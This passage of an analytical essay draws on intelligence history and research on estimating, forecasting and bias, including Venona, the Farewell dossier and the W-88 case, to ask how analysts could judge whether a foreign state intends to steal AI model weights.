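A leader who is bluffing has reason to put troops on a border, where the other side can see them, but no reason to spend money secretly on reserves, which frightens nobody. Russia also moved blood supplies towards the border, and Washington said that Russian spies were recruiting Ukrainian officials for a puppet government. Expensive preparations that a state hides are therefore much better evidence of its intentions than an expensive display.

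The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst begins with odds of one to three that Russia will invade rather than bluff. A troop build-up is 90 percent likely before an invasion and 60 percent likely in a bluff, so the ratio is 1.5 and the odds rise only to one to two. Secret reserve funding might be 60 percent likely before an invasion and 10 percent likely in a bluff. That ratio is 6, which raises the odds to three to one in favour of invasion, or 75 percent. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the two signs are largely independent.

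Analysts could not base the Iran estimate on costly preparations, because the important event was that work had stopped. They relied on hearing officials discuss the decision to stop. For the Cuba and Iraq estimates, analysts had no such evidence or had false evidence, so they relied on their own ideas of what a sensible Khrushchev or a guilty Saddam would do.

Stealing model weights takes no blood supplies or reserve troops, and even the secret spending on it could be hidden in an ordinary hacking budget. Evidence of deliberations would also be harder to get than it was in 2021. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that American agencies probably could not read Putin's own communications. They thought the plan had become visible because he had to give orders to more and more people, who then had to tell others. An order to steal model weights might never reach more than a few dozen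 people.

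## Experiments and comparisons: how well people judge rivals' intentions

Case histories such as Cuba and Iraq can't show how often analysts are right or whether the methods agencies teach improve their judgment, so researchers have compared government archives, scored old forecasts and run experiments. Very little of this work tests judgments of intention directly, because researchers seldom learn what a rival's leaders really wanted.

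### What agencies and leaders look at

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined what evidence governments use to judge a rival's long-term aims. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with views of the Soviet Union in the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration. She drew on interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 documents.

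Some theorists hold that observers learn most from costly actions, such as an invasion or a binding treaty, while others hold that they infer aims from changes in military strength. Yarhi-Milo proposed that people attend to whatever evidence their job and existing beliefs make prominent, so leaders and intelligence agencies will read the same rival differently. In each case she checked whether judgments changed when the evidence changed, and whether officials gave that evidence as their reason.

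The agencies mostly judged intentions by counting weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they had long reasoned that Germany would not risk a war until it was ready. That November the British military attaché in Berlin more accurately predicted war in the autumn of 1939, but he too relied on a calculation of when the German army would be most efficient.

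Leaders relied on personal impressions. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's private assurances until German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union partly because of his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Other officials hardly changed their minds. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed Gorbachev's concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was mere opportunism.

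Yarhi-Milo did not test which approach was more accurate, because she would first have had to establish what Hitler and the Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were. Both approaches failed in the German case. Her evidence about the agencies is also weaker for Britain, where the Foreign Office rather than the military handled political intelligence, and all three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships. But the pattern in the American estimates is clear. Some of them were circular, because analysts assumed something about Soviet aims to forecast Soviet forces, then treated the forecast forces as evidence of Soviet aims.

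Yarhi-Milo, who once did intelligence work in the Israeli military, expanded the study into a 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her, she thinks leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

Agencies can't count plans to steal model weights, so those in the habit of counting would probably count something related, such as a rival's hacking units, its advanced chips or the break-ins that companies have detected. Hacking units and chips are evidence of what the state could steal and use, while the number of detected break-ins depends heavily on how hard the victims are looking. All of these figures could rise for years without any official asking for weights, so an analyst who reported the rise as growing intent would be mistaking capability for intent. Personal impressions of a rival's leader are no substitute, because a president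 who had ordered a theft would deny it as warmly as one who had not.

### Keeping score

In 1969 Abbot Smith, who helped write the NIEs, tried to work out how often they were right. He wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that this "proved to be impossible". The agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 separate judgments. Most were so easy to get right that a score of 95 percent would mean little. Many others depended on an American action that Washington never took, or concerned matters where the facts never became known.

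Even a plain forecast was hard to score. If analysts wrote that something would "probably" happen, meaning about a 60 percent chance, and it didn't, they were not exactly wrong. The warning might also have led Washington to prevent the event. And readers could be misled by an estimate's overall impression. Abbot Smith pointed out that the September 1962 estimate on Cuba contained no explicit statement that the Soviets would "probably" not send missiles, though every reader took it that way.

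He did attempt a partial test, listing important Soviet weapons and the dates when the NIEs had first predicted them, and concluded that the NIEs had predicted every major new weapon of the previous fifteen or twenty years. The test was lenient because several of the predictions said only that the Soviets "could" have a weapon by a certain date, and because it is easier to predict that a weapon will exist than to predict how many a government wants, which the missile forecasts got wrong.

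Scoring many forecasts together solves Smith's puzzle about "probably." One failed forecast of 60 percent shows almost nothing, but if an analyst makes a hundred forecasts at 60 percent, about sixty should come true. Analysts who meet this standard at every level of probability are well calibrated. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) applied this test to a Canadian government unit whose 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. From 2005 to 2011, the analysts had put numerical odds on their forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. Outside experts then checked the outcomes, which gave 1,514 usable forecasts.

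The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

| Part of the score | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | The score of someone who knew only how often the events happened overall |
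| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0.182 | How well the analysts separated events that happened from those that did not |
| Calibration error (added) | 0.016 | How far their stated odds were from the actual frequencies |

The Canadian forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes (discrimination divided by uncertainty), compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of even odds, and senior analysts did better than junior ones.

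The analysts' main fault was under-confidence. The correction that best fitted their record changed forecasts of 75 percent to 90 percent and forecasts of 25 percent to 10 percent. Applying it cut the typical gap between stated odds and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They were most under-confident on the harder questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their work to sceptical superiors learn to be cautious, which is less harmful than overconfidence but makes their warnings weaker than their knowledge justifies.

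These analysts chose what to forecast, so they may have favoured easy questions. The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this on a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could score 2,013. The analysts were again well calibrated but under-confident, and they did as well on the key judgments, which matter most to readers, as on the rest.

For anyone interested in intentions, the more serious limit of the first study is that it didn't score explanations or conditional judgments. Explanations, such as why a government had done something, made up a quarter of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports, and judgments conditional on some other event made up another 15 percent. The researchers also left a fifth of the numerical forecasts out of the main analysis because it was unclear whether they had come true. Most of the judgments in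 an estimate of intent to steal weights would fall into these three groups.

### Why people assume that others are like them

Mirror-imaging resembles a habit that psychologists have studied in ordinary people, the tendency to see one's own choices and views as common. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and 48 agreed. Those who agreed guessed on average that 62 percent of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 33 percent. In another of their studies, students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within ten years guessed that 63 percent of students shared this view, while those who didn't expect it guessed 35 percent.

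This would be reasonable for a student who knew nothing about other students, because their own choice would amount to a survey of one person. If every rate of agreement from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, the correct estimate would be 67 percent after a single "yes" and 33 percent after a single "no." The students' guesses were close to these figures. But they knew a good deal about other students, and should have given that knowledge more weight than their own choice. In later experiments people learned how others had answered and still gave their own answer too much weight.

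Analysts who predict a rival's behavior by asking what their own government would do are relying on a single example. This is a sensible first guess when they have nothing better, and in the 1960s it would have predicted the Soviet missile force better than the analysts' theory about deterrence did. It is a mistake when the rival is in a different position. A government whose companies lead in AI has little reason to steal weights, so its restraint is poor evidence about what a government whose companies lag behind would do.

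Ross and colleagues also asked students to describe the character of people who had agreed or refused to wear the board. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about a person who agreed than about one who refused, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. People tend to treat behaviour like their own as a normal response to circumstances, and unfamiliar behaviour as a sign of character. This habit could lead analysts to assume that a rival thinks as they do (mirror-imaging) until it does something their own government would not, and then to decide that it is aggressive by nature.

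The false-consensus effect has held up well. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) describes a 1985 review of 115 tests that found a moderate effect, and several further studies up to 2025. One of these, by Furnas and LaPira, covered people closer to government, including lobbyists and journalists. *A Comment on "The People Think Waht I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that such people misjudged public support for a policy by about ten percentage points in the direction of their own opinion. Working in politics evidently doesn't remove the bias, though these people were judging their own country rather than a rival.

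### Imagining the rival's point of view

An obvious way to judge a rival better is to try to see the situation through its eyes. Critics of the Cuban estimate urged this on Kent, who resented it. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether it works for people in general. Across 25 experiments, volunteers tried to read emotions from faces, spot fake smiles, detect lies, or predict a stranger's or partner's opinions. Only some were told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. About two thirds of people surveyed beforehand expected the instruction to help.

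Overall, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It tended to make them rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no better. Setting aside one's own views can even make judgments worse, because people are alike in many ways.

The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted the other's answers to 20 statements of opinion. Those who used whatever method they liked got 4.9 exactly right on average, and those who spent five minutes imagining a day in their partner's life got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6. Partners who could ask about only half of the statements improved on that half and not on the others. People in every group were about equally confident, and on average thought they had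 got nearly 14 right. In a later review, *Through a Looking Glass, Darkly*, Epley and Eyal concluded that asking people directly is the most widely effective way to learn what they think, and that people can't tell when they are using a method that works.

*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports experiments in China and the United States in which the effect of considering the other side's position depended on what people already believed about that side. Someone sure that the other country is hostile may just imagine that hostility in more detail. In *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), Abbe reviews behavioural research on the two countries for American security officials. She recommends understanding how Chinese habits of judgment differ from American ones, but warns that using perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperceptions carries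 risks.

This research gives some support to Kent's distrust of red teams, since officers who play a foreign leader can draw only on their existing ideas about that leader. A red team may still suggest possibilities that nobody had considered, but it shouldn't make anyone more confident that a particular possibility is true.

An intelligence service can't question a rival's president the way a person can question a spouse, and the president would lie. The nearest equivalent is to obtain the private discussions of the rival's officials, as American agencies did for the Iran estimate.

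### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known formal remedy for bias in intelligence work is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised and American and British government handbooks recommend. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and every significant item of evidence in a grid, then marks whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The analyst sets aside items that fit every explanation equally well, since they don't help to choose between them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it, and checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.

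The procedure aims to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. An analyst using it on Iraq would have noticed that obstruction of inspectors fitted several explanations. But the grid leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 foreign intelligence services have a requirement for model weights. Of those 10, 6 ask their agents who can reach an AI company's servers. Of the other 90, 9 ask the same question because they want source code or customer records. An analyst who learns that one service has asked the question will probably mark it as evidence against the hypothesis that the service has no requirement for weights, and the grid will then point to a requirement. But 9 of the 15 services that ask have no such requirement.

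The grid also treats each item as separate, so several reports from one source, as happened with Curveball, can count several times.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on fifty working analysts, randomly assigning some to use it on a problem with a calculable correct answer. Those analysts did not follow all the steps, and they were less likely to take account of how common each possibility was. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. An earlier paper on the same experiment had reported that the ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that, in a separate experiment, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order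 in which evidence arrived.

Researchers had more success improving the analysts' accuracy when they adjusted each person's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged the results across several people.

ACH may help analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss, a benefit these experiments could not detect. Dhami and colleagues gave their analysts a fixed set of possible answers, but in 1962 and 2002 hardly anyone had listed the true explanation. Making a list might have prompted somebody to consider that Khrushchev thought the risk was low, or that Iraq had disarmed and couldn't prove it, though no experiment has shown that it would.

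*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes analysts' training more broadly. Agencies warn against overconfidence but pay almost no attention to under-confidence, even though the Canadian results suggest that some analysts are under-confident. Warning against one error may only push people towards the other, and it doesn't reduce random differences between analysts who see the same evidence.

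### Tournaments and teams

Forecasting tournaments offer better evidence about what improves judgment. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes a large one funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 political events over two years. The consistently better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, better informed about politics and more open-minded, and they revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability helped, as did working in teams whose members shared information and explained their reasoning. Forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1.

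Groups don't always help, however. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues ran a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Groups initially rated the adversary as more resolute than individuals did, then changed their minds less when they received new information. One difference may be that tournament teams received regular scores, so they learned when they had been wrong. The agency representatives who go through an NIE line by line are more like Kertzer's groups, because they may never learn whether they were right about a rival's intentions.

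### Students, forecasters and secretive governments

The evidence of bias applies to intelligence work better than the evidence of accuracy does. False consensus appears in both students and political professionals, and secrecy probably makes it worse by leaving analysts with less information to check their assumptions against. Imagining the thoughts of a distant leader who conceals them also seems unlikely to work when imagining a spouse's thoughts did not, although a specialist with decades of study may do better than a volunteer with five minutes.

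*The Damocles Delusion* reports that people who feel their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling and see greater threats. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the writings of American officials in the Cold War. An American analyst might therefore exaggerate a rival's intent to steal from AI companies partly because the United States is ahead. Leaders of a rising rival might likewise see more danger in American AI even as their own state grows stronger, which could make them want the weights more.

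Good forecasting records apply much less well to judging whether a state intends to steal weights. Scorers could check the Canadian and tournament forecasts against events that became public, usually within a year or so, but a successful theft may never become public. Most forecasters also faced no opponent trying to mislead them, whereas a state planning a theft would try to.

An agency could still ask its analysts to forecast related questions that will have public answers, such as whether prosecutors will charge anyone within a year with stealing model weights for a foreign state. This would reveal who was overconfident and give analysts practice with feedback. But charges depend on detection and on prosecutors' choices, so an analyst could predict them well and still be wrong about what the foreign government had ordered.

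## Documents from inside foreign collection programmes

A country targeted by espionage sometimes obtains the foreign government's own documents, so analysts can read what that government ordered instead of guessing. The United States obtained such documents on Soviet spying against its atomic bomb project, Soviet collection of Western technology in the 1970s, and Chinese knowledge of American warheads. These are the closest precedents for the theft of model weights because in each case a state wanted something that a rival had spent heavily to develop.

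### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union could probably produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their forecasts became more precise but less accurate over the next two years, according to Steury (2005) in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September. The CIA's estimating office still gave the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test (Burr, 2009).

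The analysts had very little direct evidence, because the Soviet Union had stopped publishing anything useful on nuclear physics. They based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project and assumed that a uranium shortage would slow the Soviets. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons could yield up to 60 tons of uranium. Analysts saw that the shipments pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the bomb's explosive. But they believed the Soviet Union lacked the ore to supply them, because they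 gave more weight to prewar geological surveys than to the evidence from the plant. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The same analysts calculated a "worst case" in which the Soviet project advanced from then on at the American pace. This gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit", but the Soviets succeeded four months earlier. The calculation was a form of mirror-imaging, since it treated American speed as the fastest possible. Unlike the Americans when they began, the Soviets knew that a bomb would work. They could also read what Washington had published about the American project, and they had spies inside it.

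Burr writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. The analysts' most probable date was almost four years late, so allowing for espionage would have corrected roughly a quarter to a half of the error. Without the spies, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, within the range the analysts had given in 1946. Their mistake about uranium probably contributed at least as much to the error as their neglect of spying. British intelligence also relied mainly on uranium supplies, but forecast a bomb by January 1951.

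American analysts knew that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the bomb project. They thought the Soviets had gained nothing useful, because a country short of ore could not exploit the information, and they still held this view in July 1950. Burr recounts that at a congressional hearing in October 1949, a senator doubted that the Soviets could have found the best method without outside help. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, credited the quality of Soviet science.

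### The Venona messages

Army codebreakers outside Washington already had better evidence from a project later named Venona, in which they had been studying thousands of coded telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad since 1943. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), a history by the American codebreaking agency, explains that a Soviet clerk first replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a page of a "one-time pad". Nobody can break such a message if each page is used only once, but the Soviet manufacturer had printed some pages twice. If two messages, *a* and *b*, share random numbers *r*, subtracting one from the other removes them, since (*a* + *r*) − (*b* + *r*) = *a* − *b*. Codebreakers can then start to work out the code underneath.

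In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a KGB message, sent two years earlier, that listed the leading scientists on the American bomb project. Other messages showed that the KGB called the project ENORMOZ and had an officer in New York in charge of spying on it. In April 1945 Moscow told the KGB's New York office that information from one agent was "of great value". According to AFSA (1950), a report by the codebreakers' new agency, the FBI and British intelligence identified the agent as the physicist Klaus Fuchs in August 1949, the month of the first Soviet atomic test.

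These messages proved that Moscow had sought the secrets, but they left much else unknown. Codebreakers could read 49 percent of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 1.8 percent of those from 1942. They never identified an important agent codenamed PERS. They identified Theodore Hall, a young physicist, but the government did not prosecute him. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, an Energy Department history, explains that the government had too little other evidence and would not reveal Venona in court.

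Secrecy also kept Venona from the people estimating Soviet progress toward a bomb. The Army told the FBI about the messages in 1947, but nobody officially briefed the CIA until 1953. The analysts who dismissed espionage had therefore probably never seen the best evidence of it. Moscow was better informed because of two agents. William Weisband had worked among the codebreakers since 1945, and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby received summaries of the decoded messages from 1949.

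Reading the Venona messages would probably not have corrected the estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The messages showed what information Soviet spies had sent home in 1944 and 1945, but not how far Soviet engineers had got in using it. Analysts convinced that Moscow lacked uranium could have believed the messages and still expected no bomb before 1951.

### Clues without documents

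In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss recalls that he and a few other American officials came to suspect an organised campaign. About a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Soviet computer specialists got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before they arrived to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the tour.

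The officials who set intelligence priorities were not persuaded. Weiss lists their replies, which included "no evidence", "not usual Soviet practice" and "no sources". The United States had no collection requirement on the subject in the early 1970s, so hardly anyone was looking. A lack of evidence means little if nobody was asked to look for it, and analysts can easily check whether anyone was before they report no sign of a foreign requirement for model weights.

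Weiss's suspicions were correct, but his clues were weaker than they seem in hindsight. Each was consistent with opportunistic spying as well as with a central plan, and Soviet engineers would have wanted to see American computer firms anyway. A better clue was President Nixon's 1974 ban on selling the most powerful computers to Communist countries. Soviet leaders who needed such machines then had to build them or steal the technology.

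### How the Soviet requirements system worked

The documents came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Directorate T collected. French intelligence codenamed him Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, which covered the programme's goals, achievements and unmet objectives and named more than 200 Line X officers. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Vetrov's spying ended in early 1982, when he killed a fellow KGB officer. Investigators then discovered his espionage, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

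The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) made public much of what the American government had learned. The paper named no author, but Robert Gates, then head of analysis at the CIA, hinted that his agency had written it. He wrote in covering notes to acquaintances that they might find "the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

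The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated Soviet weapons development, was at the centre of the system. Designers in 12 industries asked for particular Western machines or documents, and their ministries forwarded the requests. The VPK ranked them by how badly a project needed the item and how many projects could use it, as the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology* explains. It then turned the approved requests into written requirements, set a spending limit for many of them, and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) or other bodies, including East European services. A state committee processed what came back and monitored how industry used it. Each year the VPK reported the results to the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee.

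The 1985 paper reproduces three requirements.

| Item wanted | Who asked | Who had to get it | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on three IBM 370 computers | Ministry of the Radio Industry | KGB | The request also asked about new IBM projects |
| Computer memory for cruise missiles | Aviation, communications and electronics ministries | KGB | "Most critical" priority, up to 170,000 roubles |
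| American tester for memory chips | Ministry of the Electronics Industry | Ministry of Foreign Trade and KGB | Up to 4.5 million roubles |

The Soviets got the tester and copied its design. Some requirements also named the firm, or even the person, that had the item.

This evidence documents the second of the four steps of intention, the collection requirement, and a budget and a named agency come close to showing the third, a decision to act. The papers also show that the demand started with engineers. The request for a chip tester came from a ministry with a production problem, so an analyst watching Soviet leaders for an order to steal one would have seen nothing. A requirement for model weights might likewise begin with a laboratory that has fallen behind, and a leader might see it only as a line in an annual report.

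### What the figures mean

In the early 1980s the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) issued more than 3,500 requirements a year and set aside about half a billion roubles, roughly $1.4 billion, to pay for them. Collectors met about a third each year, wholly or in part. The material helped over 5,000 military research projects a year, up from over 4,000 in the late 1970s. Intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the requirements fully met in 1976–80, and for about 90 percent of those that Soviet officials considered most significant.

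Weiss gives a much higher success rate, with Line X meeting two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. He may have been counting over several years. Unmet requirements stayed on the list, so if collectors met a third of the remainder each year, they would have met 70 percent after three years (1 − (2/3)³). His figure also covers only Line X, which was one of the collectors and perhaps the best.

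A requirement for an item did not mean that Moscow would get it or that it would be useful. In military research, Soviet industry used about half of the equipment it received and only a fifth of the roughly 100,000 documents a year. The 5,000 projects benefited in very different ways. Western material changed the technical approach of about a hundred projects a year and shortened more than a thousand, while several thousand gained only a higher "technical level", which is hard to check.

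The numbers also came from people with something to gain. Soviet ministries graded the material they had asked for. The American analysts acknowledged that managers tended to inflate the savings, but thought the totals conservative. The Pentagon published the paper to win support for tighter controls, and claimed that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup".

Soviet products also provide evidence that collected technology was used. The KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified copy of Intel's 8080A, and its makers even copied the part number. Yet Weiss cites Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, Roald Sagdeev, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. Copying a chip takes years because the copier must work out its connections and then learn to manufacture it. A thief could run stolen model weights without understanding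 how they were trained, so the Soviet record probably understates how useful they would be.

Once the Americans had the Soviet shopping list, they could also tamper with the items on it. Weiss says he proposed feeding Line X altered products, and that flawed chips, turbines and plans reached Soviet industry undetected. He is not a neutral judge of the operation's success, since it was his idea. But any state that steals technology has to consider that its victim may have altered it.

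### The W-88 warhead

In 1995 the CIA acquired a Chinese document containing secret details of the W-88, a compact warhead for American submarine missiles, and of five other American warheads. It came from an official who had volunteered to help and eventually supplied about 700 documents. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (2000) reports that the CIA decided he was working under Beijing's control, and that nobody could explain why China would reveal its own theft. Intelligence services do sometimes give away real secrets to make a false defector believable, though this would have been a major secret to give away.

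The document had some value even though China controlled the source. It contained accurate American secrets, so China evidently knew something about the W-88. But it did not show who had passed on the information, or whether China had built anything with it. It also wasn't a collection requirement like those in Vetrov's papers, so it didn't show who in China had asked for the information.

The intelligence agencies concluded in a damage assessment of 21 April 1999 that China had "obtained by espionage classified U.S. nuclear weapons information" that had probably sped up its weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. They thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that "we can't determine how much they got". He did not know whether China had acquired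 blueprints or picked up secrets that American scientists let slip at conferences. China had also learned from the press, declassified reports and its own research.

The agencies also tried to explain China's motive. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, China had begun an ambitious effort to collect American nuclear weapons technology by the late 1970s at the latest. In the 1980s it realised that its missiles might not survive a first strike, which probably increased its interest in smaller, lighter warheads for mobile launchers. This explanation is plausible and starts from China's position rather than America's, but the agencies inferred it from strategy and did not cite a Chinese order.

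A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, published a more alarming report on 25 May. It concluded that China had acquired numerous American warhead designs over 20 years and was still spying aggressively. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*, two Energy Department officials had given the Senate starkly different assessments of the damage, and the committee relied heavily on the more dire one. Press accounts had suggested that China had leaped from 1950s bombs to the most modern warheads. The American Institute of Physics (1999) thought that both these accounts and the Cox Report tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability. In April, President Clinton had said that China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years.

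Scholars at Stanford published a detailed critique that December, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), *The Cox Committee Report*. In it, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston challenged the committee's facts, evidence and inferences about Chinese policy, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky challenged its claims about stolen weapons information. Panofsky also complained, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, that the committee listed losses from scientific exchanges without weighing the benefits. The dispute was about how far one could reason from China having some secret information to it having whole designs, and from there to it having better weapons. The critics did not have to show that China had stolen nothing, which the agencies' own assessment would have contradicted.

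### The case against Wen Ho Lee

Investigators made a similar leap when they looked for the thief. The Energy Department and the FBI focused at once on the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, although W-88 secrets had also gone to the Pentagon and to private contractors. The Energy Department finished its inquiry in May 1996 and singled out Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and his wife, Sylvia. According to a statement from Congress, the main reasons were that she had tried to involve herself with visiting Chinese delegations and that he had been investigated for espionage in 1982–84. The FBI opened its own investigation two days after receiving the department's report.

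The Attorney General's Review Team later found that the Energy Department had misdescribed the basis for the inquiry and then settled on Lee as the "most logical suspect". The FBI never critically examined how the department had chosen the Lees or excluded others. The reviewers found no evidence of racial bias, though one critic had called the inquiry a way to accuse a Chinese American.

In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling nuclear secrets, after nine months in prison awaiting trial. The judge apologised to him and accused officials of misleading the court about the danger he posed (Sterngold, 2000, *Nuclear Scientist Set Free After Plea in Secrets Case*). The government had virtually abandoned its case, and the plea did not establish who had given China the W-88 information. Similarly, if a copy of an AI company's weights turned up abroad, the company would know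 it had lost control of them but could struggle to identify who was responsible, because hundreds of employees, contractors and cloud engineers might have had access to the file.

### How late the documents came

| Case | Collection under way by | Documents obtained | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1944 | Codebreakers read the first relevant message in December 1946 | The identities of several agents |
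| Soviet technology collection | 1970 | 1981 | How much the material really helped |
| American warheads | Late 1970s | 1995 | What China took, in what form, and from whom |

The shortest delay was two years, and even then the evidence didn't reach the analysts who needed it. The other two delays were more than a decade. Each set of documents also came to light through luck: a printing shortcut, a disaffected officer and a volunteer whom Beijing controlled. Other collection programmes may have avoided such slips, so we can't tell from the documented cases how common these programmes are.

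Similar delays would make documents almost useless for protecting a particular model, because newer models may overtake it within a year or two. The documents would be more useful for judging a state's habits. The VPK carried unmet requirements forward and added about 15 percent more each year, so even an old list would have been a good guide to what Soviet industry still wanted. Since about 2009, hacking has taken over much of this work. It can leave traces on the victim's computers within days, but those traces seldom include the order to steal.

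## What has been observed against AI companies up to December 2026

On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled ..." for economic advantage. The US government had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole trade secrets for Chinese companies. Hackers leave traces in their victims' networks, so security companies could compare the pledge with what the hackers did next. Hacking fell sharply, but only some of the possible causes involved a change in the Chinese government's intentions. It is just as hard to infer a state's intentions from what AI companies have reported since then, and there is less data.

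### The 2015 pledge

The American security company FireEye investigated break-ins for many of the victims. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye thought worked from China or in China's interests. Of these, 182 hit American networks. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing appeared to be keeping its promise, in a story Fortune ran as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

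But the fall in intrusions had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit to the United States in September 2015, and Beijing may have arranged that dip to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye's analysts had several explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and centralising their hacking units, and his anti-corruption campaign was punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. In February 2013 FireEye's investigators published a report tracing years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army. The US Justice Department charged five army officers in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit the press reported that Obama was considering sanctions. China's hackers may also have had more urgent work closer to home, because disputes with Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines were getting worse.

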